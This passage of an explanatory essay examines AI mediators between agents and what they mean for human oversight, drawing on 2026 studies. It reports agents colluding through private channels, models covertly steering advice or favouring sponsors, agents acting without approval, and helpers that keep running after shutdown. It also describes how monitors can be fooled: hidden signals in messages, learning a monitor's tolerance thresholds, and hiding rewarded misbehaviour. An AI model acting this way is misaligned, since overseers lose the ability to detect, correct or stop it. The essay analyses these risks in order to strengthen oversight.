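A mediator's owner can also harm the agents while following its published rule. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models a firm whose AI assistant passes messages between two workers. Each worker knows the local conditions and privately prefers a stronger or weaker response to them than the firm wants. The assistant first announces a precise or vague forecast for the whole project. The workers then send reports, which the assistant forwards unchanged, and choose their own actions. They do worse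 if their actions don't match.

A precise forecast helps the workers adapt to the project, but it can also make their reports less informative. When the forecast is high, a worker who prefers a weaker response gains by claiming to want a stronger one, because the claim changes what the other worker does. Workers then can't communicate their preferences credibly. This hurts them more than it hurts the firm, because the firm doesn't want them to accommodate each other's private aims.

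When matching actions matters relatively little, the firm's best policy can therefore leave the workers worse off on average than direct talk without a forecast would. In one of the paper's examples, its formulas imply that the firm's expected loss falls by about 0.2% while the workers' rises by about 0.9%. When matching matters more, both sides gain from the assistant, because the workers would report only local conditions with or without it.

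One remedy is to let the workers refuse the assistant. Sinchaisri and Wang show that the firm may then have to keep the forecast vague over a wider range of conditions, which keeps reports about preferences honest more often. In the cases they solve, the firm still gains, but by less.

Language models can also serve the company that deploys them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which, after gentle encouragement from the operator, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper then tested short requests that users could add. The most effective request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. However, an agent that receives one private recommendation has nothing to compare it with, unlike a user who asks for a table of flights.

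Even without a sponsor, a model may bring in its own views. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and found that they covertly steered advice towards their own opinions, which leaves control with the developer. A model that adopts its user's view instead would give the user control, but a mediator has at least two users and might favour whichever argues more forcefully. Direct talk may dilute the developer's influence if the agents use models from different companies, but it doesn't remove it, since every agent runs on a model that somebody trained.

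Legal duties could supplement the technical remedies. Yang and Nyarko describe their mediator as an information fiduciary, which may not use either side's information against that side. Critics of this idea object that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Defenders reply that the law already handles people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for a mediator that serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. The objection is stronger for a platform that earns a commission on every deal it recommends.

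## What a central mediator does for human oversight

One hundred agents that talk directly to each other form 4,950 pairs, and a human supervisor might need to follow the conversation between any of them. If the agents communicate only through a mediator, there are just 100 connections, and they all meet in one place. The argument that mediation helps oversight builds on this in four steps:

1. The mediator keeps one record of every report and recommendation.
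2. It follows one published rule, which people can inspect before the agents start.
3. Supervisors have one place to apply limits, such as a ban on certain joint actions.
4. They also have one place to stop the agents if something goes wrong.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from experiments without a mediator, and each step holds only under further conditions.

### What the record leaves out

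A mediator can record only what passes through it. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how much an observer can learn from agents' messages. In their simulated workplaces, agents with a shared goal discuss a task on message boards and then act. For example, a team might divide up software jobs where each agent knows only its own skills and free time.

The researchers measured collusion in two ways. A language model read the messages and scored them from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 5. The researchers also calculated how much each agent could have gained by choosing a different action. If the suspected colluders came closer to their best possible results than the other agents did, the difference counted as the coalition's advantage.

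They then gave two randomly chosen agents a private board, without suggesting any improper use for it. Across 19 models, the average score for collusive talk rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so that increase could easily be chance. Some of the talk may have been harmless. A score of 2 covers mild coordination that could be normal teamwork, and in one of the paper's examples an agent mostly suggests avoiding duplicate work.

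A supervisor who read only the messages would suspect some teams whose results were normal, and could miss agents that gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A mediator's record is more useful if it includes the agents' actions as well as their reports.

Reading private messages can help when agents really are colluding. In 40 pairs of runs, Nakamura and colleagues told two agents to maximise their own joint reward. In one run of each pair, a monitor read the agents' private board and used the public board to report any coordination it found. This cut the two agents' average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, although the confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.71 to 6.06.

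That monitor was set up to look in the right place, but agents can also coordinate through unintended channels. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, describes real cases where agents did this in settings meant to keep them independent. In one case the developer, OpenAI, had deliberately switched off its monitoring, so the incident doesn't show whether monitoring would have worked.

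Adding a mediator doesn't close the other channels agents can use to coordinate. Even their visible actions can be a channel. For example, Anthropic's seller agents matched each other's public prices without any private messages.

### Reading the record in time

A mediator that exchanges one report and one recommendation with each of 100 agents every minute handles 12,000 messages an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds per message can read 120 an hour, so reading everything would take 100 people.

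*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that reviewers under this kind of load start to trust the automated output too much, approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. The report suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when reviewers reach it. Automatic checks can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, which leaves people more time for the rest. Organisations can also plant known errors among the requests and measure how many the reviewers catch.

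A mediator makes it easier to slow agents down, because it can hold back its recommendations until a reviewer is free. But this works only if the agents wait for the recommendations, and waiting reduces the speed that makes agents useful.

A software monitor can read the whole record, but it has its own weaknesses. Anderson recommends that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family, because copies of one model may go wrong in the same way at the same time. He also warns against relying on an extra monitor to fix behaviour that training rewards. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, models have an incentive to learn to hide it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the monitors' scores out of the agents' training.

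Even a short record can mislead. A buyer's agent may read the delivery date 03-07-2026 as 7 March while a supplier's agent reads it as 3 July, and an auditor reading the log will think they agree. The log also doesn't show why an agent reported what it did.

Agents might also hide signals to each other in ordinary-looking messages. Paraphrasing messages before passing them on blocks many such signals, but not all. A mediator that follows a fixed rule and takes only short reports leaves less room for hidden signals, because one agent's report can reach the others only by changing what the mediator recommends to them.

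### Opening private recommendations to an auditor

A mediator can hide each agent's recommendation from the other agents and still show it to supervisors. At the loading bay, an auditor can read both recommendations without weakening either agent's reason to obey, as long as neither agent learns anything from the auditor before acting. The auditor can also check things no single agent can, such as whether the mediator favours one side more often than its rule allows.

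Blocking individual recommendations is riskier than reading them. Under the best scheme, an agent told to hold back can't tell whether the other will hold back too or go ahead. Suppose a supervisor cancels every draw in which the second agent would go ahead, and the mediator draws again. If the first agent knows this and is told to hold back, it can infer that the second agent was told the same. It then gains by going ahead, so it has reason to disobey and the scheme no longer works. Supervisors who want a veto over individual recommendations should therefore include it in the published rule, and the designer should check that agents would still obey.

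Publishing old records can also cause trouble if the same agents meet again, because their earlier reports may reveal costs or deadlines that still matter. An auditor who keeps the records confidential avoids this but becomes another party the agents have to trust.

### Published rules with penalties

A published rule lets people predict what a mediator will do, but it doesn't ensure that agents will behave as intended. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a public system of penalties in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Each of the two firms was run by a language model and could make two products. The firms couldn't message each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits, and could collude by each specialising in one product.

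Some firms had no rules about collusion, while others had a ban in their prompt. In the third version, a simple program checked quantities and market shares each round for signs of collusion, and a second program imposed penalties from a published list:

- a warning
- a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200
- a temporary suspension from the market

Firms could earn back good standing. The system recorded every penalty in a log whose past entries could not be changed, and a digital fingerprint identified the version of the rules in force.

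The researchers ran each version 90 times, using three models alone and in mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market exceeded their levels in the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
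| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average score in all six combinations of models. The ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties deter collusion if the chance of triggering them, multiplied by their size, is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the monitor reacts one time in three, the penalty has to be at least $900. A ban without enforcement carries no penalty, so it does not meet this condition.

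Publishing the penalties wasn't enough to make firms comply, however. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, while firms under the ban saw the same fixed text each time. This feedback may account for some of the improvement.

The result also depends on the collusion score, which used specialisation and market concentration, the same two measures that the monitor watched. Firms could therefore have lowered their score by learning what the monitor tolerates. For example, one condition for relief from penalties was a concentration index (the sum of the two firms' squared market shares) of at most 0.65. A split of 77% to 23% meets that condition. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests that collusion became less rewarding, but the fines probably account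 for part of the fall.

This system punishes agents without recommending actions or acting for them, so it isn't a mediator. Supervisors could use the same approach for agents that talk directly to each other, if they can observe the results and impose fines. The experiment is therefore better evidence for enforcing published rules than for mediation.

### Agents that won't wait for approval

Agents that willingly accept human correction are called corrigible. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents can each be corrigible alone but not together, so supervisors who use individually corrigible agents may still need enforcement.

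In this model, an agent can act, ask a human for approval, or switch itself off. It wants what the human wants but is unsure whether its action would help or harm. If the human never made mistakes, asking would always be at least as good as acting, because the human would block harmful actions. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, the agent asks only when it is uncertain enough about the result for the human's judgement to be useful.

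In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. The manager knows how profitable each campaign would be but sometimes picks the worse option. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. The table shows the profit that each agent expects for the company, with the first agent's estimate first:

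| | Second launches | Second asks | Second cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent cancels, each agent prefers asking for approval (0.49) to launching without it (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But in the only equilibrium without randomness, both launch without approval. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

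Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together if the combined profit is the sum of the two separate profits. They find that this result can fail under many other ways of combining the profits.

A recommending mediator can't solve the problem in this example. Cancelling is never the second agent's best choice, so the first agent can rule it out. Launching then gives the first agent more than asking does, whether the second launches (−0.10 against −0.18) or asks (0.41 against 0.39). Once the second agent expects the first to launch, its best choice is to launch too (0.10 against 0.03). The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both to launch. Talk can't help either, unless it changes what the agents believe about the campaigns.

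A delegation mediator could ask for approval on behalf of both agents, but it would have to give the first agent a reason to delegate. If the first agent stayed out and launched without asking while the mediator still asked on behalf of the second, the first agent's expected payoff would be 0.41, compared with 0.39 if it delegated. Cancelling the second campaign in response would make staying out even more attractive. The mediator would have to threaten to launch the second campaign without approval at least 4% of the time if the first agent stayed out, and few managers would accept a mediator that threatens to bypass them.

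Taking away the agents' ability to launch campaigns themselves would be simpler. If every launch has to go through a mediator that needs the manager's permission, the agents' beliefs no longer matter. This is the strongest case for having one place to apply limits, but it requires the mediator to control the only route to the action, so a mediator that only recommends actions isn't enough.

The agents keep running when the mediator is switched off. Without its recommendations, they are back in the original game, possibly with no agreed way to play it. If they have delegated to it, the rule needs to specify a safe default, such as both holding back at the loading bay. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with orchestrators, whose helper agents may keep running unnoticed after the orchestrator stops. They recommend passing a shutdown signal down to every helper and giving helpers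 a time limit in case the signal fails.

### Agents from different organisations

How much a supervisor can do also depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by a single organisation, shared systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The organisations in a shared system may agree on the rules themselves, or a mediating party may set them.

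A mediator's record is probably most valuable in systems that several organisations share. Each organisation's logs and monitoring normally stop at its own boundary, so nobody can trace a chain of events from one company's agent to another's. A mediator can record what crosses the boundary. Investigators still need each organisation's own logs to find out what happened on either side, with a lasting identity for every agent and a named person responsible for it.

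A mediator's operator can suspend an agent from the shared system, but perhaps only the organisation that runs the agent can shut it down. Neither can undo a binding deal alone, or recall data already sent. Any remedy then depends on cooperation, contracts or courts, which are much slower than agents. A mediator can help by holding large or unusual deals for human approval before they become binding.

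In an open environment, a supervisor can require its own agents to use a particular mediator, but it can't require this of agents run by others.

### The risks of a single centre

The features of a central mediator that help supervisors also make it dangerous. If it fails, every agent loses it at once, and if an attacker or a self-interested owner misuses it, every agent is exposed.

Nakamura and colleagues show how much influence a central position can give. In their simulated hospitals, one agent distributed shared supplies to the departments. The researchers told small coalitions of agents to secretly benefit themselves without harming overall results. Coalitions that included the supply agent came closer to the best result possible for their members, averaging 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the best possible. Coalitions of departments alone averaged 0.20 to 0.32. Overall results stayed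 close to normal, so a supervisor who checked only the total would have noticed nothing. A mediator that allocates resources would have similar influence, though the supply agent wasn't itself a mediator.

Using several mediators makes a complete failure less likely. If 100 agents share one mediator that is unavailable 1% of the time, they all lose it at once. If ten mediators, each with the same 1% downtime, serve ten agents each and fail independently, the average number of agents affected is the same, but a complete failure is extremely unlikely. The failures won't be independent if all ten mediators run on the same model or the same company's servers.

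Several mediators also have to coordinate with each other. If the two agents at the loading bay use different mediators, each might tell its own agent to go first. One solution is for four operators to run the secret-sharing protocol that agents can use to replace a mediator. No single operator could then bias the recommendations or read the reports. Supervisors would need the cooperation of several operators to open the record, which protects against abuse but could delay an urgent investigation.

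Separate auditors can limit the power of whoever runs the mediator. The operator chooses the recommendations, and the auditors can read all of them but can't change them. This works only if the auditors are independent of the operator, and each auditor with full access adds another way for secrets to leak.

Loss of privacy is a problem even if everyone involved is honest, because a language-model mediator has to keep many parties' secrets apart. Reid and colleagues cite an older test in which models leaked private information in about 40% of summaries of multi-party meetings, despite explicit instructions not to. One remedy is to let the model work with placeholders, while a separate program inserts the real values only where the recipient is allowed to see them.

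Another option is to collect less information. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. A record with less information is safer to keep but gives investigators less evidence.

Voluntary participation is a further check on a mediator, since agents can leave if it treats them badly. Leaving helps an agent less if everyone else already uses the mediator. Voluntary participation also weakens oversight, because agents with something to hide can leave too. In Ng and Shen's market, a supervisor who relied on the mediator's record would have missed about two fifths of the trades.

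One possible compromise is to let agents coordinate however they like, with or without a mediator, but require payments and other important actions to pass through a gateway that records them and can block them. The gateway would still be a central point of failure, but it would have less power than a mediator because it wouldn't choose the agents' actions or need to know their private information.
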